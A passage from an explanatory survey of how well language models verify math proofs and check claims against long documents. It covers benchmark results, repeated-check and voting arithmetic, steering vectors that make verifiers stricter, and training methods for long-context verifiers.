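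The best model tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, had a Balanced F1 of 87.9%, while GPT-4o had 61.9%. Many later papers use the benchmark to compare smaller open models, whose scores say little about the strongest verifiers but do show how checking breaks down. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* reports these results for two models with a basic prompt or as reference baselines:

| Problems | Qwen3-8B: wrong step located | Qwen3-8B: correct solutions accepted | Llama-3.3-70B: wrong step located | Llama-3.3-70B: correct solutions accepted |
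|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 54.6% | 96.4% | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| Competition (MATH) | 58.4% | 83.0% | 46.0% | 94.3% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 54.0% | 76.1% | 32.8% | 93.2% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 53.8% | 73.4% | 29.0% | 88.0% |

As problems get harder, Llama-3.3-70B still accepts nearly everything and locates fewer errors, while Qwen3-8B locates about as many errors but rejects more correct work. On *Hard2Verify*, where stronger generators wrote the solutions, Qwen3-8B located the error in only 12.8% of wrong solutions, even when it reasoned at length first. Llama-3.3-70B located the error in 4.4%.

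Verifiers do better on easy problems. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that rewrites reasoning in a formal notation and checks it step by step. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, it had an error recall of 90.3% and a precision of 89.5%. The number of checks grows with the number of steps, so checking long solutions takes a lot of compute.

For process reward models, the quality of the step labels seems to matter more than the training method. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) scored 9.2% higher than ordinary supervised training in the same set-up. The older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result because it had much more step-level supervision, and a model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly. Similarly, in a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, a reward model trained on human step labels scored 56.5%,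 while one trained on how often each step led to a right answer scored 31.5%.

### Proofs at university level

*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, tests whether verifiers can judge a whole proof rather than find a slip in a calculation. Its verification part has 888 model-written proofs of problems from university courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a student contest. The team had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, judge each candidate proof several times, then kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied and dropped those that were easy for it to judge. Because this selection favors hard cases, a verifier would score higher on an ordinary sample of proofs.

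Experts with PhD-level training then labelled each proof. They recorded the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole proof, and any recoverable errors before it. Recording only the first error could miss the fatal one, because a harmless typo may come long before it. For example, one proof tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. The error in step 9 is fatal because the proof has shown that any shortest curve must be a circle, but never establishes that a shortest curve exists.

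The benchmark's "Rough" Balanced F1 scores only the verdict, not the reasons given for it. The table shows Rough results for six of the eleven model configurations tested, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two rates.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 76% |
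| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% | 72% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4% | 67% |

Much of the spread in Balanced F1 comes from differences in how strict the models are. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts almost every valid proof but also most invalid ones. It trails GPT-5.5 by 22 points on Balanced F1 and by 9 on balanced accuracy, which penalises such an imbalance less.

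The labels may also make lenient models look somewhat worse than they are. Under the scoring instructions, a proof counts as correct only if the experts recorded no errors, including recoverable ones. Some of the "invalid" proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted might contain only small errors that a human referee might also let pass.

In the paper's error analysis, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs. It missed a reasoning error in 74 of them, such as an important claim introduced with "clearly" but never proved, and a structural error in 25, such as an argument that doesn't prove the full result. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

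### Training a better proof verifier

The same team needed an automatic grader for the proof-writing part of the benchmark, so they trained one from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. They tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained with reward for verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
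| Trained with reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| … with extra expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| … and repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| … and eight passes per proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Rewarding the verifier for sound reasons helped it reject more invalid proofs, even though this test scores only verdicts. Training on extra labelled proofs then made it reject proofs too readily, because the team had picked difficult proofs for labelling and most of them contained errors.

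Fixing that imbalance brought the largest gain. The original generators repaired faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and strong models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repairs. The team then trained on about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. Acceptance of valid proofs rose by nearly 25 percentage points, while rejection of invalid ones fell by less than 3.

The final 82.1% is well above GPT-5.5's 70.6%, but the comparison has some problems. The trained verifier checked each proof eight times, although it was already ahead with one pass. Its prompt can include a reference solution, which the benchmark's ordinary prompt for other models leaves out. That would be a large advantage if the prompts also differed this way here. Training also taught the verifier how these experts distinguish harmless omissions from errors, which is where GPT-5.5 disagreed with them.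 The test is also small, with only 94 proofs. If about half of them are invalid, the gain in rejections from using eight passes is about four proofs.

For these reasons, the 82.1% result is weak evidence that a trained 35-billion-parameter model understands proofs better than GPT-5.5 does, though they don't make the verifier a poor grader for its own benchmark.

### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

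The eight-pass rule comes from Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), who call it pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. The verifier checks the same proof several times, and a single rejection is enough to reject it. Let *r* be the chance that one pass rejects a flawed proof and *q* the chance that it wrongly rejects a sound one. If the passes are independent, then after *n* passes

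error recall = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

share of sound proofs rejected = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A verifier that catches a flaw half the time would miss it in all eight passes only 0.4% of the time (0.5^8). But if each pass wrongly rejects 3% of sound proofs, eight passes together would reject 22% of them (1 − 0.97^8). Rejecting a proof when any pass finds a flaw therefore suits verifiers that often miss errors but rarely reject sound proofs.

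A majority vote has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose each pass has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle flaw. With nine independent passes, at least one detects it 96% of the time, but a majority detects it only 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly changed performance on Olympiad proofs, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added passes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* has similar figures for Qwen3-8B on *Hard2Verify*. A vote among eight passes raised the share of correct solutions accepted from 78.6% to 92.1%, but the share of wrong solutions in which it located the error rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

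Real passes are far from independent, as results from *AdvancedMathBench* show. One pass of the trained verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. Eight passes accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones. If the passes had been independent, eight would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs (0.814^8) and rejected nearly every invalid one. The verifier mostly repeated its first verdict, so the extra passes rejected few additional valid proofs but still missed many flaws.

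Repeated verdicts are to be expected when some flaws are much easier to see than others. As with DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels, more passes don't help with flaws that the verifier never notices. If a share *b* of flawed proofs has only flaws in this blind spot, and each pass catches the rest with probability *r*, then

share of flawed proofs accepted = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)^*n*

Extra passes shrink the second term but don't change *b*. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyzes the theory of checks like this, where a proof must pass every time, and finds the same kind of ceiling. Each further pass also gives less evidence than the one before, because the flawed proofs that remain are increasingly those whose flaws the verifier can't detect.

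Using different models should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. A common way to express the overlap is the effective number of independent judges,

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 on a text-classification task amounted to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges of chatbot responses at 3.51 independent ones. In that study, two judges that differed only in their training seed (the random starting point) had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These numbers measure how much a vote is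 worth, so they don't translate directly into error recall under the pessimistic rule. Still, they suggest that eight passes by one model are a poor substitute for eight independent reviewers.

Huang and colleagues improved repeated checking by changing how much of the proof each check covers. Their "progressive" version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With up to seven checks, GPT-5-mini's Balanced F1 on 1,000 graded Olympiad solutions rose from 76.8% to 83.3%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%.

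Part of that fall may come from errors that the benchmark's graders missed. Huang and colleagues read samples of the proofs that the graders had marked correct and the verifier had rejected. They sorted the verifier's objections into critical errors that the graders had missed, minor errors, and nonsense.

| Verifier | Critical error | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
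| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The samples are small, and the team was reviewing errors attributed to its own method. But if the classification is about right, strong verifiers now find errors that expert graders miss, and benchmarks count those finds as false rejections. *AdvancedMathBench*, however, attributes nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections to excessive strictness. Both findings could be right, since the benchmarks use different graders and proofs. An independent panel would have to re-read the disputed proofs to settle how often the strongest models reject sound work.

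### Do good solvers make good checkers?

In *AdvancedMathBench*, models that were better at writing proofs tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs for the right reason, but worse at accepting valid ones. The comparison covers 31 exam-level problems used for both writing and checking proofs, with 91 proofs to check. It uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The proof-writing ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking for rejecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with the ranking for accepting valid ones. Its correlation with the ranking for Balanced F1, which combines the two, was only 0.21.

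The better provers were stricter verifiers, and on these problems their strictness hurt about as much as it helped. GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable proofs most often (62%) but rejected nearly half of the valid proofs it checked. GLM-5.2 wrote acceptable proofs far less often (36%) but had the best Balanced F1. I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking of individual models, since GPT-5.5 did best on verdicts over the full set of 888 proofs.

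The paper also argues that a model can avoid a type of error in its own proofs and still fail to notice it in others' proofs. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs failed because of structural errors, yet 25 of the invalid proofs it accepted had one. These counts are at best weak evidence for the claim, because other models wrote many of the proofs GPT-5.5 checked. If structural errors are common in those proofs, it could miss 25 of them and still catch most.

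Outside mathematics, *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for questions about sound recordings. Six models wrote 3,872 chains of reasoning, in which 41% of the steps were wrong, often because the model reported a sound that wasn't there. Eleven models then marked each step as right or wrong. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to be better critics, with clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering but scored 42.1 as a critic, not far above the 37.2 for random marking and below the 46.4 for the smaller 3B version. Gemma-4-E4B was less good at answering but scored 50.5 as a critic. The best critic, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 67.9, though a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had helped produce the labels.

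Zhao and colleagues also found that most of the stronger open critics were worse at judging their own reasoning than at judging that of other models. A model that misheard a recording while answering may well mishear it again while checking, another form of the blind-spot problem.

### Steering a model towards criticism

A verifier may miss an error because it can't recognise the error, or because it leans towards accepting the work it checks. Two 2026 papers investigate this by changing a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

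In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning, then had the model continue the reasoning and write a final answer. On grade-school problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning, yet gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. In one case the reasoning ended at $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. The models openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time.

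Phan and colleagues concluded that the models detect some errors without mentioning them. They tested two other explanations, that the models had memorised the answers or that they ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. The pattern persisted when the researchers used new problems, when they hid the question so that only the corrupted reasoning remained, and when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above".

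To isolate this ability, they took 1,000 questions and compared runs in which a model silently recovered from a planted error with ordinary runs on the same questions. They averaged the hidden states over the final answer in each run, and the mean difference between the two kinds of run gave them a "critique vector" *v*. During later runs they added a multiple of it at one layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α*v*

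A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative α less so. The words the vector makes more likely include "Wait", "however" and "Nope".

Setting α to 1 raised the share of errors found on ProcessBench by about 5 percentage points, and negative values lowered it. In one arithmetic test, a model had accepted 9 + 20 = 30 after checking it twice, but with the vector added it identified the correct sum as 29. The vector had a larger effect on recovery from planted errors, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90% when added and lowering it to just above 50% when subtracted. On problems without planted errors, the gains were small and a few scores dropped slightly.

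The experiment shows that this direction influences error detection, but part of its effect may be a general tendency to object. When steered, Qwen3-4B also accepted somewhat fewer correct solutions. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* separates error detection from this tendency more directly. It compares a verifier's hidden states just before it wrongly accepted a faulty step with those just before it correctly rejected one. Adding the difference cut Qwen3-8B's false acceptances on competition problems by up to a third, and a second vector, built to make the verifier more lenient, cut false rejections by up to 56.5%. When applied to every solution, each vector reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

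The signal appears at the line break before the paragraph in which the verifier discusses a step, so the verifier already leans towards a verdict before writing its reasons. In the failures that the team examined, the written check often repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When the team added the stricter vector, the verifier recalculated and identified the mistake, which suggests that it already had the ability to find the error.

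To avoid the trade-off, the team trained a small classifier to predict from the hidden states whether a solution was correct, and used its prediction to choose which vector to apply. On *Hard2Verify*, a specially trained 20-billion-parameter verifier then located the first error in 37.3% of wrong solutions, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of correct ones, up from 76.2%. Leniency therefore explains some of the missed errors, but the steered verifier still failed to locate the first error in most wrong solutions.

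## Does a long source document make checking less accurate?

Small models and many models from 2024 check claims less accurately when the source document is longer, and some stop giving usable verdicts. The source, such as a contract or a novel, can be thousands of times longer than the claim. Stronger models lose less accuracy, and at least one model from 2026 judged summaries as well with 100,000 tokens of source text (about the length of a short novel) as with 16,000.

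### Padding the evidence with irrelevant text

The cleanest way to measure the effect of length is to add irrelevant text while keeping the claim and evidence the same. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked five open models whether a block of evidence supported or refuted a claim. They padded the evidence with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas until the input reached about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. At each length, they put the evidence in 11 positions, from the start of the text to the end. The models also judged the claims with no evidence, and with the evidence but no padding.

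The table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS, a set of claims that people can check against Wikipedia. Supported and refuted claims are about equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns give the lowest and highest accuracy across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim alone | Evidence, no padding | Padded, evidence at the start | Padded, evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 76% | 56–70% | 46–53% |
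| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 81% | 79–80% | 55–69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% |

When the evidence was at the start, the last three models did about as well as they did without padding. When it was in the middle, Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate at every length than when given only the claim and no source. Larger models did much better, although Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy still fell from 83% at 2,000 tokens to 71% at 8,000.

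Averaged over all positions, accuracy was usually lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000. The two Qwen3 models instead did worst at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered. With the evidence in the middle, Qwen3-8B scored 55% at 4,000 tokens and 69% at 16,000. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the models' attention or training might cause trouble at particular lengths, but they didn't test this. Comparing only two lengths can be badly misleading, because someone who tested Qwen3-8B only at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens would expect it to do even worse at 16,000.

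Some scores are too low to be explained by the model missing the evidence. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate change, Qwen3-8B scored 79% when given only the claim, but between 33% and 47% when the evidence came four fifths of the way through the padded text. A model that ignored the source should have stayed near 79%, so the padding must have changed how it answered, perhaps by pushing it towards one of the two verdicts or by making it answer in an unusable form.

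The experiment stops at 16,000 tokens, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. Its padding is also on unrelated topics, so it is easy to tell apart from the evidence. In a real document, such as a long contract, several clauses may look like the relevant one.

### Choosing between answers about long documents

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 128,000 tokens. In its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, a reward model reads a document and a question, then picks the better of two answers or ranks up to four. The tasks include answering questions, summarising, citing sources and working with code. The team often produced plausible but worse answers by giving a generator a shortened document, or one with distracting text added. They then used an automatic measure, such as word overlap with a reference summary, to determine which answer counted as better.

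In a first experiment, four models judged pairs of answers about single documents and about artificial reasoning puzzles, with 150 pairs per length range. When the source text was under 1,000 tokens, the best model was almost always right about the documents. At 4,000 tokens, all four models fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the puzzles.

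A score of 0% on a choice between two answers can't come from poor judgment alone, since random guessing would score higher. The team inspected the failures and found many outputs that ignored the required format or the document, and others whose explanation contradicted the verdict. These models would be useless as verifiers at that length, but their scores don't show whether they could still tell a good answer from a bad one.

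The fall at 4,000 tokens also doesn't carry over to the full benchmark, which covers more kinds of task:

| Model | 4K tokens | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 59.5% | 60.5% | 52.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
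| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% |

Here Llama-3.3-70B is the best model at 4,000 tokens and doesn't drop below 50% until 16,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B score highest on the longest documents. The tasks change with length, so this probably doesn't mean that the two models check longer texts better. Questions about a single document make up about 45% of the benchmark's longest items but 4% of those in the 4,000-token group. Comparing models at one length is therefore safer than following one model across lengths. At 128,000 tokens, the models' scores differ greatly, and size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about equally large.

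Most of these models were from 2024 and already a generation old when Tang and colleagues tested them in 2025. The main exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-8B. The results are good evidence that a reward model that scores well on short chats can fail completely on long documents, but they are out of date as a guide to what verifiers can do in late 2026.

### Checking summaries of novels

*LongNovel* (2026) tests newer models on a more natural task. The verifier reads a passage of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens from a novel, along with a summary, and decides whether the summary contains a hallucination, meaning a claim that the novel contradicts or doesn't support. The passages come from 29 Chinese novels and from English books. Models made some of the errors while summarising and were instructed to plant others, for instance by swapping a name or reversing cause and effect.

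Half of the summaries at each length are faithful. The table shows how many wrong summaries and how many faithful ones each model judged correctly at the shortest and longest lengths.

| Model | Errors caught, 16K | Faithful accepted, 16K | Errors caught, 100K | Faithful accepted, 100K | Balanced accuracy, 16K → 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 73% | 84% | 82% | 84% | 79% → 83% |
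| GPT-5.2-chat | 77% | 80% | 78% | 70% | 79% → 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 68% | 66% | 76% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 59% | 96% | 38% | 98% | 78% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 58% | 93% | 36% | 98% | 76% → 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 97% | 18% | 78% | 57% → 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 lose about the same amount of balanced accuracy on long texts, but their mistakes differ. DeepSeek-v3 still accepts nearly every faithful summary but misses almost two thirds of the bad ones. Claude rejects more faithful summaries and misses more bad ones than it does on shorter texts. GPT-5.2-chat catches as many errors as it does on shorter texts but raises more false alarms.

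The longest setting has only 100 summaries, so small differences mean little. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens runs from 58% to 76%, and its score at 16,000 tokens falls just inside that range. The share of errors DeepSeek-v3 caught fell from 58% to 36%, and a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-v4-flash, the newest model in the test, shows no sign of decline at any length, although it misses about one bad summary in five.

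The columns differ in more than document length. The target length of the reference summaries grows from 900 to 1,500 words, so longer novels also come with more claims to check. More claims mean more chances for a false alarm, which might explain part of GPT-5.2-chat's decline. For inputs above 16,000 tokens, the team also changed a setting that extends the open models' context window.

The oldest and smallest models failed as they had in *LongRM*. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, gave no valid verdict on any text of 64,000 tokens or more. The team read its outputs to check that their software hadn't missed valid verdicts, and found that the model had either repeated itself endlessly or written a new summary of the novel.

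GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of cases where the summary put events in the wrong order. A wrong number may conflict with a single sentence in the source. To catch a wrong order, the verifier has to find both events in separate passages and work out which came first.

Most models also did better when the prompt put the summary after the novel rather than before it. At 100,000 tokens, moving the summary from last to first lowered Claude's balanced accuracy from 67% to 48%, no better than guessing. Putting the text being checked last is an easy precaution, but Qwen3-8B did better at that length with the summary first.

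Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results. At 100,000 tokens it raised Claude from 67% to 75% and lowered DeepSeek-v3 from 67% to 61%. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer some further evidence in *General Decision Models* that a verifier doesn't always have to reason in writing. They tested decision models, which return a choice and a probability without writing text first, on 10,938 questions with inputs mostly below 20,000 tokens. Their SII-Decision-27B answered 79.2% correctly. Qwen3.8-27B, the model they built it from, scored 79.5% when it reasoned at length and 73.8% when it didn't.

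The decision models did best where the input contained the evidence, and fell behind in medicine, finance and law, where a question may require knowledge that isn't in the input. This is encouraging for checking claims against a source. However, most of the questions are multiple choice, and the overall scores combine short and long inputs, so they don't show how accurate quick decisions remain as the source gets longer.

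### When the verifier never sees the evidence

Some verifiers fail on long documents simply because they don't read the whole document. Companies often check answers with small classifiers because a large model is too slow and expensive to run on every reply. Many of these classifiers can read only about 8,000 tokens, so the system cuts off the rest of the document. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, give the example of an answer that says a contract allows termination with 30 days' notice. If the relevant clause comes late in the contract, the classifier never reads it.

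Liu and colleagues built a classifier that reads up to 32,000 tokens and marks each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. They tested it on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports, with invented claims planted in half of the answers. The source documents averaged 17,500 tokens. The classifier detected 55% of the errors, compared with 6% for a classifier limited to 8,000 tokens, for which the team had to shorten 95% of the documents.

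Because the two classifiers read different amounts of each document, this comparison measures the harm from discarding text and doesn't show that reading a longer text makes a verifier less accurate. The new classifier also makes many errors. It misses nearly half of the invented claims, and its recall and F1 of 0.50 imply a precision of about 46%, so more than half of its flags are wrong. On short documents it did somewhat worse than an established 8,000-token classifier, with an F1 of 0.77 against 0.79 for whole answers and 0.53 against 0.62 for single tokens.

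Its advantage is speed. It takes about 63 milliseconds to process a 24,000-token input, or 47 if the computation stops after 16 of its 22 layers. On the team's validation data, the shortened version kept 97% of the full model's F1. A service could run such a check on every answer and send the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate model. That would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't catch the errors the classifier missed.

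### Why the evidence gets lost

Even if the whole document fits in the context window, the verifier may fail to use the right passage. Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment isolates this problem well because it moves the evidence without changing the claim, the evidence itself or the total length. Tang and colleagues found that attention inside a model was too low on the passages that mattered for its answer and too high on irrelevant ones. Measures of attention are an uncertain guide to what a model is using, but this result fits the effect of position.

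A verifier can also mistake a passage that resembles the evidence for the evidence itself. In one of the novels, an emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellion, after 70,000 others have left for a different war. A summary in *LongNovel* says that he sent 70,000 soldiers against the rebellion. DeepSeek-v4 gave this summary full marks, probably because the number appears in the novel in connection with him. The excerpt was from the 16,000-token set, so extreme length didn't cause the error. But longer documents tend to contain more names, dates and numbers that a verifier can confuse.

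Invented claims are also harder to check against a long source. A verifier can accept a true claim as soon as it finds a sentence that supports it. But if a summary of a book describes a conversation that never took place, the book may contain no sentence that contradicts it, so the verifier has to check the whole book to conclude that the conversation is missing. The longer the book, the more text it has to check for the same claim.

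The truncated classifier in Liu and colleagues' test suggests that some verifiers don't handle missing evidence properly. Losing half of a document should make a careful verifier reject more claims, because it can no longer find support for many true ones. This classifier instead accepted 94% of the invented claims. Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to evidence outside the window. But an invented claim has no support in the remaining text either, so the classifier seems to have accepted claims unless something in that text gave it a reason to reject them. DeepSeek-v3's growing leniency on long novels would fit the same pattern, though the benchmark can't confirm it.

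Training on short inputs may cause several of these problems. Training a reward model only to compare short chat replies does little to teach it to search a document. If that is the main cause, training on longer inputs should help a great deal. If the models have a more basic limit, the problems would be much harder to fix.

### Training verifiers on longer inputs

It is hard to get reliable labels for long documents, because the models that would supply them have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues got around this by labelling short texts and lengthening them afterwards:

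1. They picked out the passages of a long document that mattered for judging an answer.
2. A strong model read only those passages and wrote a judgment.
3. The team put the discarded passages back, so that the text reached its full length of up to 128,000 tokens.
4. The model in training learned to give the same judgment from the full text.

They mixed these examples with ordinary short ones so that the model would keep its ability to judge short inputs. They added a second stage to keep models from giving verdicts that contradicted their own explanations. In this stage, several reward models scored each answer separately. The explanation behind the score with the most agreement became the preferred example, and explanations behind scores with little agreement became examples to avoid. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took at most 36 hours on eight GPUs.

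| Model | 128K, before | 128K, after first stage | 128K, after both | Short inputs, before | Short inputs, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.2% | 67.8% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 0.8% | 63.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 57.0% | 80.9% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 74.8% | 80.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy rose sharply on the longest documents, and only Qwen3-8B lost much accuracy on short inputs. Part of the improvement must come from models learning to answer in the right format, particularly for Con-J-Qwen2-7B, which had almost never given a correct verdict before. Selene-Mini-8B is better evidence of improved judgment because its accuracy started above 50%.

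The same models did much worse at the lengths in between. After both stages, Qwen3-8B scored 55.5% at 16,000 tokens and 53.3% at 32,000, barely better than guessing. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better there, the items at those lengths may be unusually hard or their automatic labels unreliable. Gemini's average on the whole benchmark, which includes the rankings, is 40.9%, not far above the 37.5% that guessing would get. The best trained model reached 43.9%, and Tang and colleagues emphasise that their small models match Gemini.

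*LongNovel* gives a more convincing result. The team trained Qwen3-8B on about 5,400 novel excerpts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, then tested it on books that weren't in the training set. At 100,000 tokens, about three times the length of the longest training excerpts, balanced accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The trained model caught 54% of bad summaries, up from 18%, and accepted 98% of faithful ones, up from 78%. Balanced accuracy for the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 58% to 72%.

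Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the same procedures produced the training and test summaries. At 100,000 tokens, at least 38 of the 50 faithful summaries were human-written ones that Gemini 3 Pro had condensed, while other models wrote or altered many of the bad ones, so a verifier could learn to recognise writing style as well as errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* reported a similar problem, in which a critic trained on errors inserted by rules did poorly on other material. When the *LongNovel* team left the planted errors out of the training data, Qwen3-8B still reached 71% at 100,000 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens it stayed at 58%, compared with 77% after the full training. A test on summaries by models that had no part in the training data would show how much of the skill is general.

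Fine-tuning was not enough for every model. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 53% to 72% at 16,000 tokens, but the model still scored only 31% at 100,000 tokens, mostly because it continued to give invalid answers.

Liu and colleagues found another obstacle when they extended their classifier to longer inputs. Such models are normally trained to fill in hidden words, but nearby words usually give enough clues, and training this way on long documents made the model worse at using distant text. They therefore hid words that had also appeared much earlier in the document, so that the model needed the earlier text to recover them. They also penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for what the model had already learned. In a controlled test, the model could then use information up to about 2,000 tokens away, compared with 1,000 after ordinary training. Both versions performed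 poorly beyond 4,000. A verifier that accepts 32,000 tokens may therefore use only a small part of that input well, which might be one reason their classifier misses so many errors.

### Splitting the source

An alternative is to cut the source into short pieces and check the claim against each one. Verifiers are more accurate on short texts, and no piece is long enough for them to overlook evidence in the middle. The difficulty is combining the separate verdicts into one.

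Suppose a contract makes twenty pieces, and the verifier rejects a claim if any piece seems to contradict it. False alarms then add up as they do when a verifier checks one proof many times. With a 3% false-alarm rate per piece and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one false alarm on a true claim is

1 − 0.97^20 = 46%

To keep that chance down to 5%, the rate per piece would have to be below about 0.26%, though the limit would be somewhat higher if the mistakes overlap.

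The opposite rule accepts a claim if any piece seems to support it. The verifier then rejects few true claims, because one supporting passage is enough, but it has twenty chances to mistake a passage for support of a false claim. With a 3% chance of that mistake per piece, it would accept 46% of false claims. Under either rule, splitting the document turns a small error rate per piece into a large one per claim. The choice of rule only determines whether the verifier wrongly rejects true claims or wrongly accepts false ones.

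*LongNovel* tested a version of this with a system that cut each summary into pieces of about 75 characters and matched each piece with a section of the novel for the verifier to check it against. If a piece failed, the verifier checked it again against the whole text, and the system rejected the summary only if a piece failed both checks.

| Model and method | Errors caught, 100K | Faithful accepted, 100K | Balanced accuracy |
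|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3, whole text | 36% | 98% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-v3, split | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2-chat, whole text | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2-chat, split | 82% | 68% | 75% |

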